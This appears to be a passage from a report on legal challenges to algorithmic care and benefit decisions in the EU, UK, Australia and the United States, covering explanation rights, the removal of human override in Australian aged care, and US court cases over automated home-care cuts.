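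The leading case, decided in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA would not tell her how it had weighted her data, and argued that the bank had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could not have obtained an explanation from either company, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have counted as making the decision.

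In February 2025 the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be. If the company claimed the details were trade secrets, it had to give them to the regulator or court, which would weigh its interests against hers.

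For someone in Joan's position, such an explanation might be that her score would have passed the threshold for night care if the record had included last spring's fall. She could check that against her medical records without understanding any statistics. UK courts may take both rulings into account but do not have to follow them, because they came after the UK left the EU's legal system. The UK's new wording, which concerns human involvement in taking the decision, also makes the SCHUFA argument harder to use.

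### Which care systems are high-risk under the EU AI Act?

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The right applies when a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, and they consider that effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The person affected does not have to show that the decision was solely automated, so the right also covers decisions that a human signs.

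The right depends on Annex III, a list of high-risk uses. The most relevant entry covers AI that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. A system can escape if it only does a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence the result, but not if it profiles people. Common care systems would probably fall as follows:

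| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| A predictive model that recommends who gets publicly funded care, or how much | Yes |
| A points formula with rules written entirely by people | Probably not, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover such software |
| An AI transcription tool that drafts a neutral summary | Often not, because it does preparatory work |
| A transcription tool that also suggests whether the person is eligible | Probably yes |
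| A risk score that selects families for child protection investigations | Unclear, because an investigation is not obviously a benefit or service |

The gap in child protection is the most surprising, because removing a child is among the most serious things a public authority can do. The case for treating the score as high-risk is stronger if the authority also uses it to allocate family support.

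This summer, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026) postponed the main duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Public authorities and their suppliers have until 2 August 2030 to make systems already in use by December 2027 comply, unless someone significantly changes the design sooner. This grace period covers a type and model of system, so it could still apply if an authority installed a new copy of an old product in 2028.

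The legislators did not amend Article 86, the right to an explanation. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026 under the general rule in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the Act's amended timetable. But the provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A person who asks for an explanation before then could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the Annex III list, and the authority could reply that no system on the list is legally high-risk yet. It would be unwise to rely on the right before December 2027, and for some existing systems it may not be dependable until 2030.

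The postponed duties would also help people trace errors to AI. Organisations that use an Annex III system to make or assist decisions about people will have to tell those people that they are using it, and keep any system logs they control for at least six months. Joan's main difficulty in England is that nobody has to tell her in the decision letter that AI wrote the summary.

### One risk score under both systems

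Suppose a council uses a model to estimate the chance that an older person will go into hospital within six months if night care stops. It marks anyone below 20 per cent as suitable for a reduction. Joan scores 18 per cent because her last fall is missing from the data. Her social worker, who agrees with the model in 98 of 100 cases, also agrees with it in Joan's.

| Question | England | An EU country |
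|---|---|---|
| What if the worker just clicks "confirm"? | The decision is solely automated, and the four safeguards apply | Article 22 applies |
| What if the worker reads the file and still nearly always agrees? | The decision probably falls outside Articles 22A to 22D | The score itself may be the decision under the SCHUFA ruling |
| What explanation can she demand? | A specific one if the decision was solely automated; otherwise her data and the Care Act's written reasons | How the system used her data, if Article 22 applies; later, the AI's role under Article 86 in either case |
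| Can she correct the missing fall? | Yes | Yes |

The two systems differ most in the second row. In England Joan would need to show that the social worker's review had no substance, and a 98 per cent agreement rate would only be a reason to ask for the records of that review. In the EU she could argue that the score strongly influenced the outcome, and the agreement rate would be good evidence.

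However, the SCHUFA ruling may not apply as neatly to a public authority that runs its own model and makes its own decisions. SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, which created the gap the court wanted to close. A single authority can be asked to explain both the model and the decision, so a court might see less need to treat the score as a separate decision. Article 86 would avoid this argument because it applies to an authority that bases its decision on the model's output, even if a social worker reads the file carefully.

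Neither system helps much if an AI transcription tool makes the same error. A summary that omits Joan's fall is not a score, so the SCHUFA argument is weak, and a tool that only prepares a summary may not be high-risk under the AI Act. In both places, she would have to rely mainly on getting the recording, correcting the record, and asking for a new decision.

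## What happened when Australian assessors could not overrule the algorithm?

Since 1 November 2025, Australian assessors of older people's home care have been unable to overrule the software that sets a person's level of funding and priority in the queue. They still interview the person and record what they find. In England, a social worker who thinks a budget formula has produced the wrong figure can argue for a different one. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australia's national government, found that the health department had administered the Australian system unreasonably.

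### From interview to budget

The program, Support at Home, pays for help such as nursing, personal care, cleaning and physiotherapy. It has eight levels of funding, up from four in the program it replaced. When it began, annual budgets ranged from about A$10,700 at level 1 to about A$78,100 at level 8.

The assessor works through a long digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) User Guide* lists what the assessor must consider and record: the reason for the assessment, the person's existing support, their health and how well they function, other matters that affect support, and a support plan. The questionnaire includes shorter tests that researchers developed separately, such as checks of memory or mood.

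A rules-based algorithm then turns the answers into a funding level, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. A separate algorithm assigns a priority category, from standard to urgent, which affects how long the person waits for the money. If Joan lived in Australia, she would need to check both results, because the tool could give her the right budget but make her wait too long for it, or give her a small budget quickly.

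Under the English scoring formula, each wrong point cost Joan £4 a week. When a program sorts people into levels instead, a mistake costs them money only if it puts them in a lower level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 to 49 points puts a person in level 4 and 50 to 59 puts them in level 5. If Joan should have 46 points but the assessor's mistake gives her 43, she loses nothing. If she should have 50 and gets 49, she loses about A$10,000 a year, the difference between the two budgets when the program began. The same small mistake about washing or walking can therefore cost one person nothing and another a lot of money, and neither can tell how it affects them without knowing the rules.

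Joan could not easily save up to cover a shortfall either. Under the Department of Health and Aged Care's *Support at Home program classifications and budgets* (2026), a person can carry over no more than A$1,000 or 10 per cent of their quarterly budget, whichever is higher, in unspent money to the next quarter.

An assessor can still correct a wrong answer. But suppose every answer is right and the assessor thinks level 4 is unsafe for Joan, because she gets up three times a night and the rules give that little weight. With no answer to correct, the assessor may be tempted to exaggerate her disability until the level rises, which would help Joan but leave a false record for the next reader.

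Even an assessor who notices the algorithm's error cannot act on it, so this is a different problem from automation bias. Under the UK regulator's draft guidance, a system that assessors cannot overrule would count as solely automated.

### How the override disappeared

Officials told a Senate hearing that the decision to remove the override was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The change took effect with the new Aged Care Act about a year and a half later. At the hearing, independent senator David Pocock asked what the assessors were for if they could not override the tool and it did not use their written observations.

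Many people in the sector seem to have learned of the change late. HelloCare (2026), an aged care news site, reports that assessors had been told they would be able to apply clinical judgement to the tool's results. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the system the government introduced a fundamental betrayal of what the group had intended.

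Internal emails show that officials were still working out how to explain the position on overrides shortly before the program started. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), released under freedom of information law, includes a message headed "Dot points on override" and marked as highly important. It was dated 14 October 2025, 18 days before the launch.

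The change also affected people who had already been interviewed. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing told staff in its *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 6 Completing an Assessment* (2026) to restart assessments that were in progress on 1 November, so that they would use the right version of the tool. These included comprehensive assessments that the assessor had finished but that were still waiting for a delegate to make the formal decision. In October 2025, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, and the average wait was 53.5 days.

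The government's critics soon compared the system with Robodebt, an automated welfare scheme that had ended in scandal. Egan (2026) reports in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* that on 9 February the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'". Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's own aged care advisory panel, made the same comparison, and 21 federal politicians from different parties signed an open letter calling for human oversight.

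### How errors combine

Each of the shorter tests in the questionnaire can be wrong about a person. Poor hearing can look like confusion on a memory test, and a frail man may be asked to stand up from a chair on an unusually good morning. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* counts 11 such tools and points out that their error rates compound when the software combines them.

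Suppose each of the 11 gave a wrong result for 5 per cent of people, and an error in one made an error in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all 11 were right would be 0.95 multiplied by itself 11 times:

chance of at least one error = 1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.43

About 43 per cent of assessments would then contain at least one error, even though each tool was right 95 per cent of the time. The 5 per cent error rate is assumed for illustration, and nobody has published a measured figure for the whole questionnaire.

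Fewer than 43 per cent of people would get the wrong budget, because many errors would be too small to change anyone's level. An error that makes Joan look more disabled could also cancel one that makes her look less disabled. If only one error in five were large enough to change the level, each tool would cause a wrong level in 1 per cent of assessments, and the 11 tools together would do so in about 10 per cent.

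The assumption that errors are independent also matters. If Joan plays down her difficulties because she is proud, she may do so in every answer, so the errors would all understate her needs. Fewer assessments would then contain an error, but those that did would contain several, which would be more likely to change the level. An experienced assessor might notice that Joan's answers don't match the state of her kitchen. The assessor can still ask her again and record a better answer, so correcting this kind of error doesn't require an override, but it does require enough time with her, and preferably a visit. Weisenberger (2026), in *algorithms make a decision where no human is accountable*, reports that one in four people being assessed for aged care never meet their assessor, because the assessment is by phone.

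Even if every answer were correct, the rules that turn answers into a level could be poor. According to Open Forum, experts helped set these rules by estimating how much support people with particular answers would need, and experts can disagree. It found no studies of how well the assessments predict which services people later use or how they fare. It also warned that the algorithm may systematically give less support than experts would, which would particularly affect people with dementia, safety risks or complicated conditions.

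Researchers could test this by asking independent clinicians to assess a random sample of people and choose a level without seeing the tool's answer. If the clinicians chose levels higher than the tool's about as often as lower ones, the disagreements might be mostly due to chance. If they nearly always chose higher levels for people with dementia, the rules would probably be at fault. Without such a study, the evidence that the tool underestimates people's needs consists mainly of individual cases and the opinions of people who work with it.

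One of those cases comes from a public petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*. Its author's partner has a brain tumour and relies on physiotherapy to keep walking. The partner was on level 3 of four under the old program and was reassessed at level 3 of eight under the new one. The old level 3 was worth roughly A$40,000 a year and the new one started at about A$22,000, so a person can stay on the same level number and still lose a lot of funding. The partner had to give up the physiotherapy when the money fell, though the petition cannot establish whether the old budget was too high or the new one is too low.

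### The case for a binding result

The department has said that funding for aged care is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently and fairly. This argument deserves more weight than its critics usually give it. The government awarded contracts worth A$1.5 billion to organisations across the country to carry out assessments. If their staff could choose the funding level, two people with the same needs might get different budgets because one assessor was generous and the other strict. A confident family might also persuade an assessor to raise a budget, while someone who lives alone and dislikes complaining would keep the original one.

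Overrides could also disadvantage other applicants. Assessors who have just visited someone at home are more likely to raise that person's budget than to lower it. If total funding is fixed, other applicants then receive less money or wait longer.

But treating everyone by the same rule is fair only if the rule measures need reasonably well. If the tool gives too little to people who need help at night, it will consistently leave them worse off than other applicants with equal needs. The government could control inconsistent overrides without banning overrides altogether, by requiring written reasons, comparing how often different organisations override the tool, and having a second person approve large changes. The written reasons would also show the department which rules most often produced bad results, and it loses that information when assessors have no way to disagree.

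The saving may also be smaller than it looks. If someone's budget is too small to pay for the physiotherapy that keeps them walking, the government may later pay for a hospital bed or a nursing home. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) argues that a preventive model of care is essential for older people's wellbeing and for keeping the system affordable, and that the government could move to such a model without redesigning the whole program.

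When families and providers complained about results, the department pointed to the information that assessors had entered. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports Ryan's reply that this "missed the point". The department's explanation may be right in many cases, because wrong answers produce wrong results even when the rules are good. But its explanation makes assessors answerable for results they cannot change, and it treats the algorithm as correct whenever the answers are correct, which is what people dispute.

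The department says it ran 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and used more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25 to improve the classification algorithm. However, the website Aged Care Guide reports that it emerged at a Senate hearing that the algorithm had never been trialled before the rollout. Rintoul's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* reports that officials also said they had not consulted anyone on the final version.

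These statements can all be true. Testing the questions shows whether assessors understand them and how long the questions take, and a large set of past assessments can show how many people would fall into each level. Neither shows whether the final rules give a particular person enough care. Checking that would have required a trial that compared the finished algorithm's results with another judgement of what people needed.

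### What the Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission welcomed it in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) and called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review. The Ombudsman had already raised the wider problem in *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), published two months before the program began, which used one man's complaint to explain why agencies need to be willing to check automated decisions.

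EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) describes the findings of the report on the aged care tool, published on 26 October. The law gave assessors no authority to replace the software's decisions, even when they judged a result clinically inappropriate. Public information did not adequately explain how the answers produced the results, and without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the royal commission into Robodebt.

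The Australian government ran Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months while unemployed. The calculation treated him as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when he earned nothing, so he appeared to have claimed too much. The government then expected him to prove otherwise, often with payslips several years old. In 2019 it conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. It had claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. It agreed to refund what it had collected, paid A$112 million in compensation under a 2020 settlement, and agreed to a further A$475 million in 2025. The royal commission into the scheme reported in 2023.

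One recommendation was that people affected by automated decisions should have a clear way to seek a review and a plain-language explanation, and that government should publish the rules and algorithms so outside experts can examine them. The other was that a public body should monitor and audit automated decisions.

The new aged care system resembles Robodebt in its secrecy and lack of human judgement, but the two are less similar in their legality. Under Robodebt, the government claimed money it was not legally entitled to. Parliament has passed a law for the new aged care system, and part of the Ombudsman's complaint is that this law leaves no room for discretion. A court may find that the department followed the law, so an older person who wants a different result may need Parliament to change it.

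The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, 20 days before the report. The Ombudsman welcomed this, but could not yet tell whether the information was detailed enough for independent specialists to recalculate people's results. Specialists could test this by applying the published rules to a set of anonymous assessments and comparing their results with the software's. A match would show that the software follows the published rules and would rule out a hidden fault like the one in Allegheny, where database queries wrongly returned zero, but it would not show that the rules give people enough care.

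The Ombudsman's main recommendation was a law letting delegates substitute their own decision when the tool's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The second ground is wider, because a budget might cover Joan's medical needs and still leave her unable to stay in her own home. The department "noted" the recommendation without committing to act on it, and pointed to a narrower way of escalating complex cases.

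Giving this power to delegates rather than assessors would help keep decisions consistent, because fewer people would use it. But a delegate who works from the finished record has the same disadvantage as the manager who approved Joan's package in England. If the record leaves out her nights, the delegate has no reason to change anything. The power would work better if the assessor could recommend a different level and explain why.

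The Ombudsman's finding of unreasonable administration concerns how the department explained and supervised the system. The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or measure how many people received a wrong one. Its evidence therefore supports restoring some discretion, but does not show how often delegates would need to use it.

### How an older person can ask for a review

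If Joan disagreed with her Australian result, she would have several steps to follow:

1. **Get the record.** She compares the decision letter and support plan with what she told the assessor. Privacy law lets her ask for the information held about her and have mistakes corrected.
2. **Go back to the assessment organisation.** If her needs have changed since the interview, she can ask for a review of her support plan, which may lead to a new assessment.
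3. **Ask the department for an internal review.** She normally has 28 days from receiving the decision to write and explain why it is wrong. An official who did not make the original decision considers it.
4. **Apply to the Administrative Review Tribunal.** This independent body can review the merits of many government decisions and replace them.

She can also complain to the Ombudsman about how the department treated her. At every stage, she can get free, confidential help from the Older Persons Advocacy Network, which is independent of the government and care providers.

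The tribunal formally offers her an appeal on the merits, which England lacks, but a tribunal that replaces an official's decision normally has only the powers the official had. If the law requires the delegate to accept the algorithm's result, the tribunal would probably have to accept it too. It could find that the assessor recorded her nights wrongly and have the level worked out again. But even though it is independent, it might have no power to find that the answers were right and the rule still set the level too low.

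The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026) gives assessors mandatory instructions and advice on good practice. Joan could use it to show that an assessor skipped a required step, but it is a simplified summary and states that it does not contain every detail of the law. To argue about the tribunal's powers, she would need the Act.

The Aged Care Guide reports the following outcomes of requests for review:

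| Outcome | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 | 24% |
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 17% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 40% |
| No legal standing to ask | 102 | 19% |
| Total | 541 | 100% |

Reviewers reached a decision in 224 cases and changed the result in 132 of them, or 59 per cent. That high rate is a good reason for someone in Joan's position to persist. People with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review, so the rate can't be applied to all assessments. A changed decision may also reflect a corrected answer or new medical evidence, so the figure is a poor measure of the quality of the rules.

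The withdrawals are harder to interpret. Some people may have withdrawn because a new assessment gave them what they wanted, and others because they were ill, tired or told that nobody could change the level. These explanations have opposite implications for how well the system works. The department could distinguish them by recording why people withdrew. The total is also small for a system that completes more than 200,000 assessments a year, perhaps because few people were unhappy or because few knew they could ask.

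### Attempts to restore human judgement

Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on health and aged care, introduced a bill in 2026 to restore the override, according to the Aged Care Guide. The partner of the person with a brain tumour says in the petition that the Senate has passed the bill and that the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives, which must also pass it before it can become law. The Ombudsman confirmed that assessors still had no override in late October.

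The Senate has also put pressure on the government by referring the whole program to its Community Affairs References Committee on 4 November 2025, three days after the launch. The terms of reference in the committee's *Support at Home Program* (2025) concentrate on whether people can get the services they need to live safely at home, what they have to pay, and how the program affects hospitals, remote areas and First Nations communities. They do not mention the algorithm. This wider inquiry matters because a person with the correct funding level may still be unable to afford the co-payments or find a care worker nearby.

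The government has responded with a new review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of how the algorithms set funding levels and priorities, and plans to publish its report in the first half of 2027.

The new route should help someone with a rare condition the questionnaire was not designed for, but it is less suited to a fault that affects many people. If the rules give too little weight to night-time care, thousands of people may have the same problem as Joan, and it would be odd to call her circumstances exceptional. HelloCare argued in June that clinicians, advocates and families wanted human judgement restored, which a modest administrative fix would not do. Much will depend on how officials define "exceptional", whether an assessor can start the process, and whether the person gets interim care while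 waiting.

The independent review is better placed to find a common fault, provided the reviewers compare the tool's results with independent assessments of the same people. But it will report more than a year after the override ended. If it finds that the rules were wrong, the government will have to decide whether to reassess everyone affected or only those who asked for a review.

### Disability budgets and the I-CAN

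Australia plans a similar change for younger disabled people. The National Disability Insurance Scheme supports more than 700,000 people. Planners have traditionally built each person's budget by deciding which individual supports are "reasonable and necessary". Participants often had to pay for therapists' reports to prove what they needed, which gave an advantage to people who could afford good ones. In 2021 an earlier government dropped a plan for compulsory independent assessments after strong opposition from disabled people, who feared that a short meeting with a stranger would determine their funding.

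Amendments passed in 2024 brought back a standard assessment in a different form. In September 2025 the agency that runs the scheme chose a version of the I-CAN (Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs), which it originally planned to start using in mid-2026. A trained assessor talks with the person about areas of daily life, such as moving around, communicating and looking after their health, and rates how often they need support and how much. The agency then uses a method set out in legal rules to turn the assessment into a total budget.

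A separate method, not the I-CAN, sets the budget, so a result can go wrong in two places. An assessor might underrate how much help a man needs to communicate. Or the assessor might rate it correctly, but the budget method might allow too little money for it. Even thorough testing of the I-CAN would reveal only the first kind of error.

Under the 2024 amendments, a participant can still ask the agency to review the budget and then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal. The assessment report is not itself a reviewable decision, and the main remedy for a faulty one is a new assessment. Under the older approach, a participant could bring evidence about a particular support, such as a night carer, and ask the tribunal to add it. A tribunal that has to apply a fixed budget method has less room to do this, as with Joan's funding level. Her aged care case suggests that a disabled person should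 check whether the final rules let anyone, from the assessor to the tribunal, depart from the calculated budget when every answer is correct and the money is still too little.

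## What have American courts done about care algorithms?

American courts have stopped several automated cuts to home care, mostly because the state had not explained them properly. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states from taking a person's property without "due process of law". In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court applied this to welfare payments. Officials must give recipients adequate notice and a fair hearing before ending a benefit the law entitles them to.

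Courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure a benefit requires. They weigh what the person could lose, and how likely mistakes are without an extra safeguard, against what the safeguard would cost the government. Someone who loses home care may end up in a nursing home, and a letter with proper reasons costs little, so the test favours requiring one.

Most publicly funded home care in the United States comes through Medicaid, a health insurance program for people on low incomes that states run partly with federal money. Medicaid rules require the state to send notice at least ten days before it cuts someone's care, and to continue the care if the person appeals in time. If Joan lived there, a letter giving her new number of hours would also have to say that the number had fallen and why, so that she could bring evidence. Even a letter that did this would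 not entitle her to any particular number of hours.

### How Arkansas turned answers into hours

For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to decide how much home care a disabled person received, commonly up to 56 hours a week, according to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage (2017). On 1 January 2016, the state's Department of Human Services replaced the nurses' judgement with a rules-based algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups.

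A nurse still visited and filled in a long questionnaire. The software scored about 60 of the answers and used a flowchart-like process to place the person in a group. Everyone in a group got the same hours of care, and the nurse could not change them. For some people, scoring three instead of four on a single item meant losing dozens of hours a month. One assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee.

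The algorithm estimated only how much care each group needed relative to the others, and the state set the actual hours. If three groups need care in the ratio 1:2:3 and the state allows 12 hours a week per unit, they get 12, 24 and 36 hours. If it allows 16, they get 16, 32 and 48. A person placed in the right group can therefore still get too little care, and correcting the software won't help them.

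The department argued that nurses' decisions had been open to favouritism and that the new method was more objective. Some people gained hours, but 47 per cent of participants lost them, according to *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) by Legal Aid of Arkansas, a non-profit law firm that represented several participants. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32 although her condition had not improved. People who later sued described going without food and lying in soiled clothing.

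### The error that came out at trial

Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, was one of the first to complain. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020) reports that the state had paid for his parents to provide 56 hours of care a week. In 2016 he and Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, sued the department in federal court. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Legal Aid Files Lawsuit Against DHS* (2016) lists their grounds as due process, the Medicaid Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act. Jacobs had advanced dementia, could not leave her bed and used a feeding tube. The algorithm had cut her care from 46 hours a week to 35.

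During the trial, their lawyer, Kevin De Liban, asked Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor behind the algorithm, to work out Jacobs's group himself from her assessment. Fries put her in a group with greater needs than the software had. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the software was using the wrong calculation and said the department would restore her hours.

The company that supplied the software had installed a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes, and had coded cerebral palsy wrongly. The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020) reports that these faults reduced care hours for hundreds of people. The company accepted that the cerebral palsy coding was its mistake. Fries did not consider the diabetes omission an error, because New York had chosen the same version and he thought the choice between the two was marginal.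 Even so, he estimated that it had disadvantaged about 19 per cent of the program's roughly 8,000 beneficiaries, or about 1,500 people. The cerebral palsy fault is the clearer example of a software error, because the diabetes omission is partly a disagreement about which rule was better.

The state's appeals process had not revealed either problem. Of 196 people who appealed before the court's ruling, only nine won, mostly on procedural grounds and with Legal Aid's help. That does not show that the other 187 cuts were right, because the people appealing could not see how the software had sorted them.

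Judge D. Price Marshall ruled for Jacobs because the department had not given her adequate notice. He ordered it to restore her hours until it explained in writing the specific reasons for the cut. The order covered only her, but the department promised in court to fix the problem for everyone. It began sending people lists of the answers that had changed since their last assessment, and then went back to using the algorithm. Dobbs had her hours restored after the ruling and cut again under the new notices.

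### *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*

The second lawsuit concerned how the state had adopted the algorithm. Arkansas law requires a department to tell the public what a proposed rule will do, but in its notice for this rule the department had not said that an algorithm would replace nurses' judgement. Seven beneficiaries sued in a state court in January 2017. Within two weeks, a judge temporarily barred the department from using the algorithm to reassess them and cut their hours.

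The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017. It agreed that the cuts were causing harm that money could not put right and that the beneficiaries would probably win their claim about the notice. It also held that they did not have to finish the department's own appeals before going to court. Justia's summary of the ruling, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*, gives an average cut of 43 per cent, but this figure was the beneficiaries' allegation. The decision rested on state rulemaking law, not constitutional due process, although people often cite it alongside the federal cases.

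In May 2018 the trial judge extended the ban to every beneficiary in the state until the Arkansas Department of Human Services had adopted the rule properly, according to the department's *Court Ordered Information*. The department then issued an emergency rule with the same method. The judge blocked it and held the department in contempt, but the state Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding. The earlier order had allowed a properly made rule, and the majority thought the emergency rule was one, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). In a dissent quoted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, Chief Justice Dan Kemp wrote that the department "appears to have circumvented" the order.

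Winning in court did not bring back the nurses' discretion. The federal Medicaid agency had approved the program on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. It told Arkansas in an email that it would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. A panel of state legislators approved the department's rules, but its chairman said they did not want this system after hearing from disabled people, the newspaper's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care* reports. The department replaced the algorithm with a different one in January 2019.

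It is hard to say how much of this the courts achieved. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the beneficiaries' lawyer, says the lawsuits were accompanied by workshops across the state, videos of people's lives and a television investigation, and credits the publicity with getting errors fixed. The department could have complied with the rulings by sending better letters and publishing a proper notice, without changing the hours of care for each group.

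### *Elder v. Gillespie* and officials' personal liability

Under the 2019 system, a nurse from Optum, an outside company, asked the questions, and an algorithm sorted people into tiers that determined whether they were eligible at all. De Liban told The Markup that about 30 per cent of people who had qualified lost their eligibility.

Three people then sued the officials who ran the program. *Elder v. Putnam* (2021), an order of the federal district court in eastern Arkansas, sets out their allegations. Ginger Elder had been receiving about 30 hours of care a week. She appealed the day after the department told her care agency that she no longer qualified, but her care still stopped on 25 March 2019, and she had none for two months. Jacqueline Dearmore's care fell from 143 hours a month to 103, and her notice did not mention the reduction. Benjamin Taylor's fell from 137 hours to under 87,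 although he had written on his appeal form that all services must continue.

The complaint also alleged that the department's computers automatically ended or reduced a person's benefits by the tenth day after a notice unless staff in several divisions entered information to stop them, which staff often failed to do. According to the beneficiaries, at least 30 people who had appealed on time lost care this way until a lawyer contacted the department. These people would have lost care while they waited for a hearing even if the assessment algorithm had been perfectly accurate.

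A constitutional protection called sovereign immunity normally prevents people from recovering money from a state in federal court for benefits it wrongly withheld. They can still ask for a court order about what the state does in future. They can also sue officials personally, but "qualified immunity" protects an official who did not violate a clearly established right.

In December 2022 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, let both kinds of claim proceed. Elder could seek an order to prevent another wrongful cut because she still faced yearly reassessment under the same system. On personal liability, the court held that the right to adequate notice was already clearly established and saw no fundamental difference from Jacobs's case, according to Justia's *U.S. 8th Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*. The officials therefore could not have the claims dismissed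 at that stage by arguing that the law had been unclear.

According to Midpage's *Ginger Elder v. Cindy Gillespie* (2022), the beneficiaries had also alleged enough about each official's part in creating or failing to fix the practice for the case to continue. The court assumed the allegations were true when making that decision, and it did not find any official liable. The case settled in 2023, before a trial could test the allegations.

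Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023) reports that each beneficiary received $120,000 and the other $100,000 went towards legal fees and costs. The department also agreed to improve its notices and to continue care automatically for people who appeal on time, unless they opt out. It extended the appeal deadline from 30 days to 35. Automatic continuation is a large practical improvement for someone too ill to notice a box on a form. However, the settlement did not replace the assessment tool, so a person could keep their care during an appeal and then lose it under the same criteria.

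### Idaho's secret budget formula

In Idaho, the dispute was about a formula that the state had built itself to set a yearly budget for each adult in a Medicaid program for people with developmental disabilities. A formula of this kind multiplies the answer for each variable by a weight, adds the results, and then adds a constant. In July 2011 the state changed the variables, the weights and the constant, according to a case summary by Midpage (2015).

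Suppose, using invented numbers, that a man scores 30 points on his assessment and the formula allows $1,000 a point plus a constant of $10,000. His budget is $40,000. If the state lowers the rate to $800 a point and the constant to $6,000, his budget falls to $30,000, although nothing about him has changed. He could check every answer on his assessment and find no mistake.

Idaho's letters gave the new budget without explaining why it was lower. The *Class Action Complaint* from the ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group, alleged cuts of up to 42 per cent. Officials refused to disclose the formula because they considered it a trade secret. People could appeal, but the ACLU's legal director told The Markup that the officials who heard appeals thought they lacked both the authority and the expertise to question the result.

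The lawsuit, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, began in 2012 and forced the state to reveal how it had built the formula. The state had started with past records, discarded most of them because they were so flawed, and used the rest. Discarding bad records is sensible, but the remaining ones may not represent everybody. If people with complicated needs had messier records, for example, the state would have discarded more of theirs, and the formula would have been based mainly on people who were easier to support.

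The court first protected people from the cuts while the case continued. It also required the state to use approved notices and provide access to the budgeting materials before making further cuts, according to Midpage's *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* (2014). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Idaho, upheld the wider version of this protection in 2015. It held that a notice must give the reasons for the intended action, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015).

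In March 2016 Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled that Idaho's system violated due process. He found that people received no explanation when the state denied them services, had no written standards and often had nobody to help them. The ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* quotes the finding that the department "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights". Winmill also struck down the formula, which went further than the Arkansas order requiring better letters.

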